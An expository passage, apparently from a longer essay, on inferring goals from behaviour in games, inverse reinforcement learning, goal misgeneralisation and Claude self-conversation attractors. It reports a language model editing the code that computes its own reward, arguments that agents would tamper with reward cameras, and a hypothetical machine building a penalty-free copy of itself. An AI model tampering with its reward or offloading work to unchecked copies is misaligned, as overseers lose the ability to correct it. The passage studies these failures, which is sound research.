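probability of action i = exp(uᵢ/δ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/δ)

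Here uᵢ is the average payoff of action i, given how the others behave, and δ is the amount of noise. As δ approaches zero, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium. The same formula describes a player who maximises her payoff plus δ times the entropy of her choices, which rewards her for varying them. Machine learning papers therefore call such games entropy-regularised.

Mistakes are informative because those that lose more payoff are rarer. If a driver keeps left 98 per cent of the time when others mostly do, the formula implies that left is worth about 3.9δ more to her than right. If she never made mistakes, we could infer only that left is worth at least as much to her as right. However, the formula gives differences in units of δ, and doubling both δ and every payoff leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to infer rewards and rationality together,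 so it has to deal with δ as an extra unknown.

There may still be too few equations to determine the payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n actions, their choice frequencies give m + n − 2 equations, so with three actions each there are four equations for nine payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs depend on a smaller number of parameters. They prove that the observed equilibrium determines these parameters uniquely if and only if there are as many independent equations as parameters, so the example allows at most four parameters.

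Noise can also let the model explain too much. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that if the researcher can choose any distribution for the errors, quantal response equilibrium fits nearly any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. Suppose a player chooses an action nine times out of ten although it pays 1 less than the alternative. Her error about the better action is spread evenly between −5.5 and 5.5. Her error about the worse action is 1.1 higher, wrapping around to the bottom of the range when it would exceed 5.5. Both errors have the same distribution and an average of zero, yet the worse action looks better by 0.1 nine times out of ten.

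Haile and colleagues don't see this as a reason to abandon the idea. The usual assumption of independent errors with one standard distribution does rule out many patterns of behaviour, and a researcher can test it by assuming that the errors stay the same across several related games. But the payoffs she infers are only as reliable as her assumptions about the noise, as with the two hollows.

### Is a regularised equilibrium unique?

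Several papers also use noise to remove ambiguity about which equilibrium players will reach. Freihaut and Ramponi write that entropy regularisation ensures a unique equilibrium. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) likewise treats quantal response equilibria as unique for a given reward function, unlike Nash equilibria.

As a general claim this is false, and driving is a counterexample. Suppose two drivers who meet get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. If each keeps left with probability p, left pays p and right pays 1 − p, so equilibrium requires

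p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/δ))

When δ is 0.25, this has three solutions, at about 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. The drivers can nearly all keep left, nearly all keep right, or choose at random. Once δ reaches 0.5, only the random solution remains. In this game, noise makes the equilibrium unique only when it is so strong that drivers no longer favour either side.

Zero-sum games, including those that Liao and colleagues study, do have a unique equilibrium. Entropy gives each player a single best response, and the players' opposed interests rule out a second equilibrium. Yu and colleagues prove a more general condition for games with any number of players. They arrange all the players' costs in one matrix C and show that the equilibrium is unique if C plus its transpose has no negative eigenvalues. This condition holds in two-player zero-sum games, where the costs cancel and the sum is zero, but fails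 in the driving game, where the sum has eigenvalues of 2 and −2.

Strong noise also guarantees a unique equilibrium in any game. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) shows that when players interact in a network and their exploration rate (δ here) is larger than the strength of their interactions, the game has a property called strong monotonicity, which allows only one equilibrium. For the two drivers, this bound guarantees uniqueness when δ is above 1, although 0.5 is enough. Such sufficient conditions and clear counterexamples leave some cases unsettled, and *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) notes in a footnote that nobody has fully studied the condition for uniqueness.

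Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that when players change δ while they learn, equilibria can merge and vanish, as the left-hand hollow did, and the final behaviour depends on the whole history of δ. Suppose that meeting on the right is worth 1.5 because the cars suit it better, and that the convention is to keep left. At δ = 0.25, drivers keep left about 98 per cent of the time. If δ rises to 0.5, the left-hand convention disappears and most drivers move to the right. When δ returns to 0.25, they stay there. In this case, the temporary rise in δ leaves everyone better off, but Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in other games exploration can make the players worse off by an arbitrarily large factor.

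They also study *potential games*, in which a single quantity, the potential, changes in step with the payoff of any player who changes her choice. With the learning rule they use, the potential plus an entropy term for each player rises until the players come to rest, so the negative of this sum is a Lyapunov function. The sum need not be the players' common objective, as the ordinary stag hunt shows. Set the potential to 0 when one hunts stag and the other hare. From there, the hare hunter gains 1 by switching to stag, and the stag hunter gains 3 by switching to hare. So the potential is 1 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare, although each hunter gets 4 from the stag and only 3 from the hare.

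If the hunters take turns reconsidering and choose by the formula for noisy choice with δ = 0.5, the long-run probability of each combination is proportional to exp(potential/0.5). They are then both hunting hare about 98 per cent of the time. An observer who knew the form of the noise could recover the potential from this record, but both hunters would still prefer to be hunting stag together.

An observer can still infer payoffs from the frequencies of the choices she sees when a game has several equilibria, because the formula for noisy choice holds at every quantal response equilibrium. If a driver keeps left 98 per cent of the time among others who do the same, she infers the same difference in payoff whether or not everyone could have kept right instead. Multiple equilibria cause a problem when she tries to predict behaviour from payoffs. Even if she has recovered the payoffs perfectly,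 she may not know which side of the road a new population will drive on.

### Changing who plays with whom

Payoffs that are hidden in one equilibrium may be revealed in another, so it helps to observe the same player with different partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis study agents whose effective reward is their own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others in their group, where a positive λ means altruism and a negative λ means spite. Suppose a cook always leaves the pot free for a colleague who enjoys cooking. She may dislike using the pot, or she may want to please him. If she still avoids the pot on her next shift, when her partner enjoys only deliveries, the first explanation gains support.

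Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, when there is one more agent than the game has places, observing each agent in two groups can be enough to determine every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. Some ambiguity remains unless the two groups differ enough in how the other agents' behaviour changes the consequences of an action.

They tested this on simulated agents in random games with three players and 512 states. All methods received the same total of 200 recordings. They scaled the errors so that random guessing has an error of 1. For their best method, the error in λ was 0.352 when all recordings came from one group and 0.024 when they came from four. Their other main method improved much less, from 0.059 to 0.040. They also simulated a kitchen with three cooks, two of whom worked at a time. Observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in λ from 0.076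 to 0.008 and the error in the cooks' own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016.

The method that improved less computes the equilibrium a candidate reward would produce and compares it with the recordings. In a game with several equilibria, it could compute the wrong one and reject the true reward. The best method avoids this by not computing an equilibrium. It estimates the agents' policies from the recordings and checks whether each is a good noisy response to the others. But both tests used agents that were in a quantal response equilibrium, so they don't show how well either method would work on human cooks.

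An observer who is also a player can create the variety herself. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who publish a patrol schedule and a poacher who reads it. Suppose the rangers and the poacher each always divide their time equally between two sites. One possible poacher values each site at 4 when it is unguarded and 0 when it is guarded. Another isn't afraid of rangers and values each site at 2 either way. Both expect an average of 2 from each site and behave identically, so the rangers can't tell which one they face, however long they watch. If the rangers spend a week at the northern site, the first poacher will go south, while the second will still have no preference between the sites.

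Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no fixed leader policy yields enough information to choose a good policy later, even with unlimited data. They propose an algorithm that chooses the leader's next policy partly to learn from the follower's response. The leader's loss from not knowing the follower's reward then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. No method can do substantially better in the hardest cases. The algorithm only has to find a reward that leads the leader to a good policy, which is easier than finding the follower's true reward and is often the task that matters.

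Economists usually can't choose what a rival does, so Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, ask how much natural variation they need. Suppose entering a market pays a firm 8 if its rival stays out and 2 if the rival enters, and the rival enters half the time. The firm gets 5 on average, the same as if entering paid 5 whatever the rival did. To separate such cases, the researcher has to see the rival follow different policies. In Liu and Lin's smallest example, with two states of the market and one rival that enters or stays out, she needs to see three policies. If she places no restrictions on the payoffs, she also needs to see a change in how the firms' actions affect the future state of the market.

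These policies can meet the mathematical requirement even when they are almost identical. If a rival enters 50.1 per cent of the time instead of 50, the average return falls from 5 to 4.994, a difference the researcher can use with perfect data but not with ordinary data. Liu and Lin write, "Identified is not the same as measured." When the variation is ten times smaller, the researcher needs about a hundred times as much data, or about ten thousand times as much if the payoff depends on what two rivals do jointly.

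Liu and Lin's example is the effect of Southwest Airlines on American Airlines, on 241 routes where both appear in the data. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the quarters observed, so there was little variation to learn from. Some effects of its presence on American's payoffs were mathematically identified, but even for the best-measured effect, the range of plausible values was about six times as wide as the range of behaviour they observed. They estimate that narrowing it to that width would take about 35 times as much information.

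## Does a trained policy have the objective its behaviour suggests?

Someone who trains a network can change its environment at will, whereas Liu and Lin had to rely on whatever an airline's rival happened to do. The trainer also knows the reward function, but that may not be enough to establish the trained policy's objective, because two different things settle. During training, the network's parameters change until further changes bring little extra reward. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the policy settles in its environment, perhaps by walking to one corner of a maze and staying there. These processes resemble the two loops of Ashby's homeostat, except that training, the outer loop, has usually stopped by the time anyone uses the policy.

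*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on the training data and then behave differently in new conditions. The setting that training reaches depends on chance and on the network's inductive biases, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

### Goals that separate outside training

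In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they usually missed the coin. The paper uses the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a policy keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it were optimising a different reward. If the agents had got stuck instead, that would have been a failure of capability.

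The agent's behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. They also examined the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Training had therefore given the policy and the critic different substitutes for the coin, and an observer who inferred the objective from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

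Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels made agents go for it far more often. Even without such levels, they reached the coin more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it had some influence on them.

An agent can also bring about the new conditions itself. Shah and colleagues trained one to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that hit them. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps didn't do this. Goal misgeneralisation can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before working out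 a sum. It then asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a policy's behaviour if the behaviour performs the corresponding task well. They don't require the network to represent the goal, so for them "collect shields" is a description that an observer supplies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats goals as represented inside the network. On that view, more training might make a policy better at pursuing the wrong goal. This would happen if the policy planned with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarding, and training improved the first while the second remained wrong.

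*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which ordinary training allows this failure. In its example, a mouse should find cheese that is usually in one corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 100, and the mouse can lose at most 1 point in any maze, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops once a policy is within 0.02 points of the best possible average can therefore stop at this one. In new mazes where the cheese is elsewhere 90 per cent of the time, the same policy could lose 0.9 points on average.

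Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible score, in whichever mazes make it largest. An adversary that looks for such mazes will move the cheese away from the corner as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. They prove that a policy within 0.02 points of the best by this standard is also within 0.02 points of the best in any other mix of the same mazes. The proof assumes that the trainer can generate the mazes that reveal the failure and that the reward is correct in them. In their experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always prevent the failure. An observer could use the same kind of search to identify a policy's objective, since she also needs situations in which the candidate objectives lead to different actions.

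Most current AI systems are trained in several stages, which raises the question of which stage their objectives reflect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in a maze. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training, with a different object in all but a few cases. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. They gave each object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often an agent chooses one object over the other. For example, if an agent chooses a red cross over a black ring by 3 to 1, and a black ring over a blue plus by 2 to 1, it should choose the red cross over the blue plus by 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was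 chosen more often in about 90 per cent of the rest, although nothing in the training required the choices to be this consistent.

What the agents learned in the first stage often persisted after the second, even if the two objects had different shapes and colours. If the objects shared a feature, the agents became more attracted to that feature, and less attracted to the new one than they would otherwise have been. Reversing the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences. This complicates the view that a goal lies in the process that selected the behaviour, because two agents can pass the same tests in a different order and end up with different preferences.

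The choice of features also varies between experiments. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more for this agent. We can't yet reliably predict from a description of the task which feature a network will adopt, but Brown and Young can predict a good deal from the training history. Their method gives an agent a few hidden variables, simulates how training would change them to earn more reward, and derives the agent's preferences from the result. It also worked for kinds of training sequence that they hadn't used to fit it.

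### Is reward the policy's goal?

These agents pursued substitutes for the coin or the cheese. A policy might instead pursue the reward itself, and seek coins only because they have brought reward in the past.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained policy pursues reward. In the usual methods of deep reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that determines how much training strengthens or weakens whatever led to an action. The network may never receive this number as an input, and it can become very good at the task without representing it. Turner concluded that reward explains how a policy developed, and that what the policy pursues is a separate question. By the same reasoning, if a button would give the agent unlimited reward but the agent never presses it during training, training never strengthens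 the tendency to press it. An agent that understood its situation might even avoid the button, since pressing it would change what the agent cares about.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue for a much more worrying conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. All the agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on what the camera sees. A capable agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. It would then discover that it can get more reward by controlling the camera than by improving the world.

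The two arguments are compatible. Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that plans to obtain reward, and Turner doubts that training will produce one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects them by treating reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. "Obtain reward" is then one more objective that fits the training data but leads to different behaviour from the intended one when the agent can interfere with the reward. It also has an advantage over the others. If human raters sometimes approve of a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, a policy that aims at approval will do better in training than one that aims at the truth. However, coins or walls may be much easier for a network to learn about than the process that computes its reward.

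Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did receive its reward as an input. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. They then replaced the expert with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following while its reward became more and more negative. This is good evidence that it wasn't trying to obtain reward, although it may never have needed to use the reward signal while the expert was reliable.

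There is a little evidence that a trained model can have reward as its objective. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on tasks that rewarded flattery and then falsifying checklists. In 45 of 32,768 later trials, it edited the code that computed its own reward. A model whose objective is reward might do this, but so might one that has learned to alter any file that records its success. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the model two such files, only one of which affects the reward, and making clear to it which one does. Whether reward is the objective may well differ from one policy to another, so there is no good reason to expect a general answer.

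### Inferring the reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that explains a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Google Maps used it to infer what travellers want from 110 million trips, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent on its measure of quality. Rawat and Rust explain that economists had long been working on much the same problem, and that both fields found that several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

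A corridor with five cells is enough to show this. At each step, an agent can move left, move right or stay. It moves right until it reaches cell 5, where there is a lamp, and stays there. The table gives three reward functions for which this policy is best if later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. The altered corridor has two more cells on the right, and the lamp is in cell 2.

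| Reward for each step | Five-cell corridor | Altered corridor, starting from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the step ends in cell 5 | Goes to cell 5 and stays | Goes to cell 5 and stays |
| 1 if the step ends at the lamp | Goes to cell 5 and stays | Goes to cell 2 and stays |
| The number of the cell where the step ends | Goes to cell 5 and stays | Goes to cell 7 and stays |

One run in the altered corridor distinguishes all three rewards, provided that the agent can navigate it. If the agent wanders aimlessly, the observer learns the limits of its ability but not which reward fits.

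Some differences between rewards never show up in behaviour. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each cell, s the cell the agent is in and s′ the cell it goes to. If γ is the *discount factor*, the value now of 1 point on the next step, we can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step without changing which policies are best. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and adding such a term is known as *shaping*. The proof is short. The Φ that the agent gains on entering a cell cancels the Φ it loses one step later, so over a whole run only −Φ of the starting cell remains. The agent can't do anything about where it started.

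For example, suppose Φ is 10 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The agent gets an extra 9 points for entering cell 2, which looks like a strong preference for that cell. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 10 points, which discounts to 9 at the time of entry. If it stays, it loses 1 point on every later step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Either way, the losses cancel the bonus, so the agent walks straight through to cell 5 as before. Because the term depends on the cell the agent actually enters, it has no effect in the altered corridor either.

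The term is no longer harmless if an observer records the reward by cell and action. She would record 9 extra points for moving right from cell 1, because that move leads to cell 2 in the original corridor. Suppose someone then builds a bridge that takes the agent from cell 1 straight to cell 3. According to her table, the agent would still get 9 points for moving right from cell 1, then get 9 for moving left from cell 3 and lose 10 for moving left from cell 2. Although her table explained everything in the original corridor, it would now lead her to the absurd prediction that the agent will go round in circles forever, because this earns it more than staying in cell 5.

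An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, according to the formula for noisy choice used in games. If the observer also knows the discount factor and how actions lead to new states, behaviour determines the reward except for its scale and for shaping terms like the one above, averaged over the possible next states. In the five-cell corridor, this is enough to distinguish an agent that likes cell 5 from one that likes to be as far right as possible, because they make different mistakes. However many mistakes the agent makes there, they cannot show whether it likes cell 5 or the lamp, because both rewards give the same number of points in every cell. Langosco and colleagues compare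 goal misgeneralisation to this second kind of ambiguity, which an observer can resolve only by changing the environment.

Even in the noisy case, very different objectives can explain the same behaviour. Suppose that in cell 1 the agent moves right 90 per cent of the time and chooses each of the other actions 5 per cent of the time. The logarithms of these frequencies are −0.11 and −3.0. As van der Laan and colleagues show, using such logarithms as the reward in every cell reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. An agent with this reward would not need to look ahead, because it would simply like moving right in cell 1 and have similar preferences among actions in the other cells. This reward can be used to compare correctly how well different policies would do in the same corridor, but not to determine whether the agent has a destination.

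### When the agent's rationality and beliefs are unknown

All these inferences assume some connection between what the agent wants and what it does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show that without such an assumption, behaviour doesn't determine the reward. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The agent in the corridor may like cell 5 and choose the best actions, hate cell 5 and choose the worst actions, or have no preferences and a planner that produces this policy regardless. All three combinations give the same behaviour. Changing the corridor doesn't help tell them apart, because choosing the worst action for the opposite reward always gives the same result as choosing the best action for the original.

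Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the odd combinations of reward and planner are almost as simple as the simplest combination that fits, since it takes very few extra words to reverse both. Preferring simpler explanations therefore doesn't rule them out. They also argued that a realistic account of a person, including their biases, is probably more complicated than any of these combinations. So the observer has to assume something about how the agent's mistakes arise, and behaviour can't justify that assumption.

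The first two combinations predict the same actions, so an observer who only wants to predict the agent can use either. But an observer who wants to help the agent has to decide whether carrying it to cell 5 would do so.

Beliefs cause a similar problem. The agent may go to cell 5 because it likes the lamp there, or because it wrongly believes the cell contains food. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that behaviour always combines beliefs and values, so an observer can't infer an agent's reward without independent knowledge of how it forms its beliefs. They suggest starting with the worm *C. elegans*, which moves towards or away from chemicals. It doesn't seem to learn that one event predicts a later one, so its movements depend on what it senses now and an observer can largely ignore its expectations. This approach seems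 reasonable for worms but offers little immediate help with a language model.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour when she knows its objective but not its beliefs. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world that correctly predicts what each decision leads to in the training environment. The agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most utility, and the observer can see that utility in the data.

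In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Suppose 40 of 100 patients naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment A would cure all 40, and treatment B would cure 20 of them. Now everyone takes a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the treatments work at this level in the other 60 patients. If A cures none of those 60 and B cures them all, the totals are 40 for A and 80 for B. In the opposite case, the totals are 100 for A and 20 for B. The AI system could believe either without contradicting the training data, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

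The observer can make the prediction if the new situation was common in training. Suppose 90 of 100 patients naturally had that level of blood pressure, and A cured all of them and B half. In the new situation, A would then cure at least 90 of the 100 and B at most 55, so an AI system that meets the assumptions would choose A. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever she saw before.

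These limits apply even when the observer knows the objective. A policy like the one in CoinRun may have adopted a substitute, and Bellot and colleagues show that nothing follows from its behaviour unless the observer assumes some link between the substitute and the utility she can see. Even a strong link supports only a weak inference. In the example with 40 patients, the AI system's estimate of A's advantage over B could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the system's definition of health agrees with the official one for at least 90 per cent of the patients who are officially well, but may differ otherwise, the guaranteed range widens to −0.64 to 0.82. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that we know the agent's beliefs and need to infer its objective, while these bounds assume the reverse, but with a trained network we often know neither.

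### A language model in a grid world

If behaviour isn't enough, we can also look inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose parameters are public. They showed it a grid as text, with walls, its own position and a goal square, and asked it to move one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model had 10 attempts at each of 10 grids for every combination of size and wall density.

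All of the model's moves in open grids were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 67 per cent in the most maze-like grids. The share of optimal moves also fell with grid size, from 97 per cent in the smallest grids to 79 per cent in the largest. Arghal and colleagues reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure, which is evidence against the model relying on simple habits such as usually going down and to the right.

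Another set of grids contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves in these grids were optimal, and 75 per cent of the rest took it towards the key. Some wrong moves would do that by chance, so the 75 per cent should be compared with the chance rate, not with zero. A further test gave the model two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without a key.

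Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't fully suppress this. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent that was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to reach the key icons displayed in the corner of the screen to show what it was carrying. "Reach the goal" and "open chests" accurately described most of what these two systems did, but both left out an attraction to keys that mattered when it no longer helped with the task.

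Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers meant to recover information from a network's internal activity. One probe identified the contents of each grid square with about 70 per cent accuracy. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. A simpler, linear probe did much worse. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map was harder to recover, but another probe's accuracy at identifying the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. Before the reasoning, that probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

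The recovered maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the map the probe recovered. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an imprecise map. However, an inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by accident. Over all moves, the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the recovered maps did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each imprecise position to a single square. The maps did better when they allowed several possible squares for each position.

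Finding the goal's position inside the model doesn't show that the model is aiming for it, because the prompt contains that position and the model could represent a useless key's position just as well. As with a thermostat's dial, the stronger test is to change the stored value and see whether the behaviour follows. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer had no effect at the points where their probes had read the map. The model's moves changed only when they altered all the layers together, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal link as an open question.

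Arghal and colleagues also had to decide how to treat runs in which the model got stuck moving back and forth between squares. In the main grids, they ended each run after one and a half times as many steps as the shortest path to the goal. If they had let such a run continue for 1,000 steps, they might have found the model spending nearly all its time in two squares. If it also returned to those squares whenever someone moved it away, the cycle would be an attractor, and it would count as the model's goal on the view that a goal is a state the system returns to. They treated these loops as failures, which is sensible because the prompt had told the model where to go, but the model's movements alone would not have justified that decision.

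### Maximisers and agents that stay within a band

The corridor also shows the difference between maximising a quantity and keeping it near a target. With five cells, an agent whose objective is to be as far right as possible ends up in the same place as one whose objective is to be in cell 5, but the first would go further if the corridor were longer.

The distinction matters because some researchers in AI safety propose giving agents homeostatic objectives. A simple version is

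reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where each i is a variable such as temperature or stock, and wᵢ is its weight. An agent asked for 100 paper clips would lose reward by making 200. The squares also encourage it to deal with the worst problem first. If two variables have equal weight and are 4 units and 1 unit from their targets, moving the first one unit closer gains 7 points, whereas moving the second gains only 1.

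The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed a related idea for animals in 2014. In their model, D is the distance between the body's state and its ideal state, and the reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. This is a shaping term with Φ = −D and no discounting. If the animal doesn't discount later rewards, its total depends only on where it starts and ends, and it gains nothing by staying healthy in between. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total becomes

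D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so the animal does best by keeping D small throughout. Maximising reward and maintaining homeostasis are then the same thing, which means that "maximiser" and "homeostatic agent" aren't opposites. The important question is whether the reward peaks at a level the agent could exceed.

Suppose two machines each keep a bin stocked with paper clips, and each bin holds exactly 100. One machine aims for 100 clips and the other aims for as many as possible. When people take clips, both machines refill their bins and stop when they are full. An observer can tell the machines apart by providing bigger bins or delivering 50 extra clips to each. A third machine might accept anything between 90 and 110 clips, and would do nothing if its bin held 95. To distinguish it from the machine that aims for 100, the observer has to look at small shortfalls like this one. To distinguish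 it from a slow maximiser, she can offer to raise the stock from 95 to 105 for a small price, which the third machine has no reason to pay.

A target also doesn't determine how far an agent will go to reach it. A machine with a target of exactly 100 clips could build a fortress around the bin to make theft slightly less likely. A designer could penalise effort, but critics point out that the machine might then build a copy of itself without the penalty and leave the work to the copy. Supporters of homeostatic objectives reply that the agent should have many objectives, and that the copy's side effects would count against building it. This works only if the objectives cover the harm the copy would do. An observer could look for the tendency to take extreme measures by offering the machine, at various prices, a lock that raises its chance of keeping all 100 clips from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

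Staying within the target range for a long time is only weak evidence that a policy has the objective of staying there. Researchers who gave language models long-running tasks with such targets report that some runs met the targets at first but later switched to increasing a single quantity without limit. These runs usually didn't recover.

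## Are the recurrent end states of language-model conversations goals?

When two copies of a language model talk to each other at length with no task, their conversations also tend to drift toward similar end states. Some researchers call these end states attractors, but their recurrence doesn't by itself show that the model was aiming at them.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report released with the model. The company connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence, then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often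 with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

Some later accounts exaggerate how often conversations end in spiritual bliss. The online post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* puts the share at about 100 per cent, but Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100 per cent is the share that turned to consciousness. The system card gives only "most" for the share that reached the spiritual ending.

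The state also appeared in automated tests where the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of those conversations reached it within 50 turns. One conversation began with a plan for hidden servers and untraceable payments and ended with lines in the style of a Zen text.

Conversations between copies of later Claude models usually end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. About 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss, but this ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. For Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, 57 to 66 per cent of conversations shrank to exchanges of single emojis. In 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances repeatedly discussed their inability to stop.

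Models from other developers can reach something like bliss. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models. A language model sorted each stretch of 14 messages into one of six phases, the last two of which, meditative convergence and symbolic compression, were counted as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

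These results are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two groups classify endings differently. For example, an exchange of single emojis could count as symbolic compression, and therefore as bliss, or as a separate ending. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in their study, to sort the messages.

### Measuring where debates end

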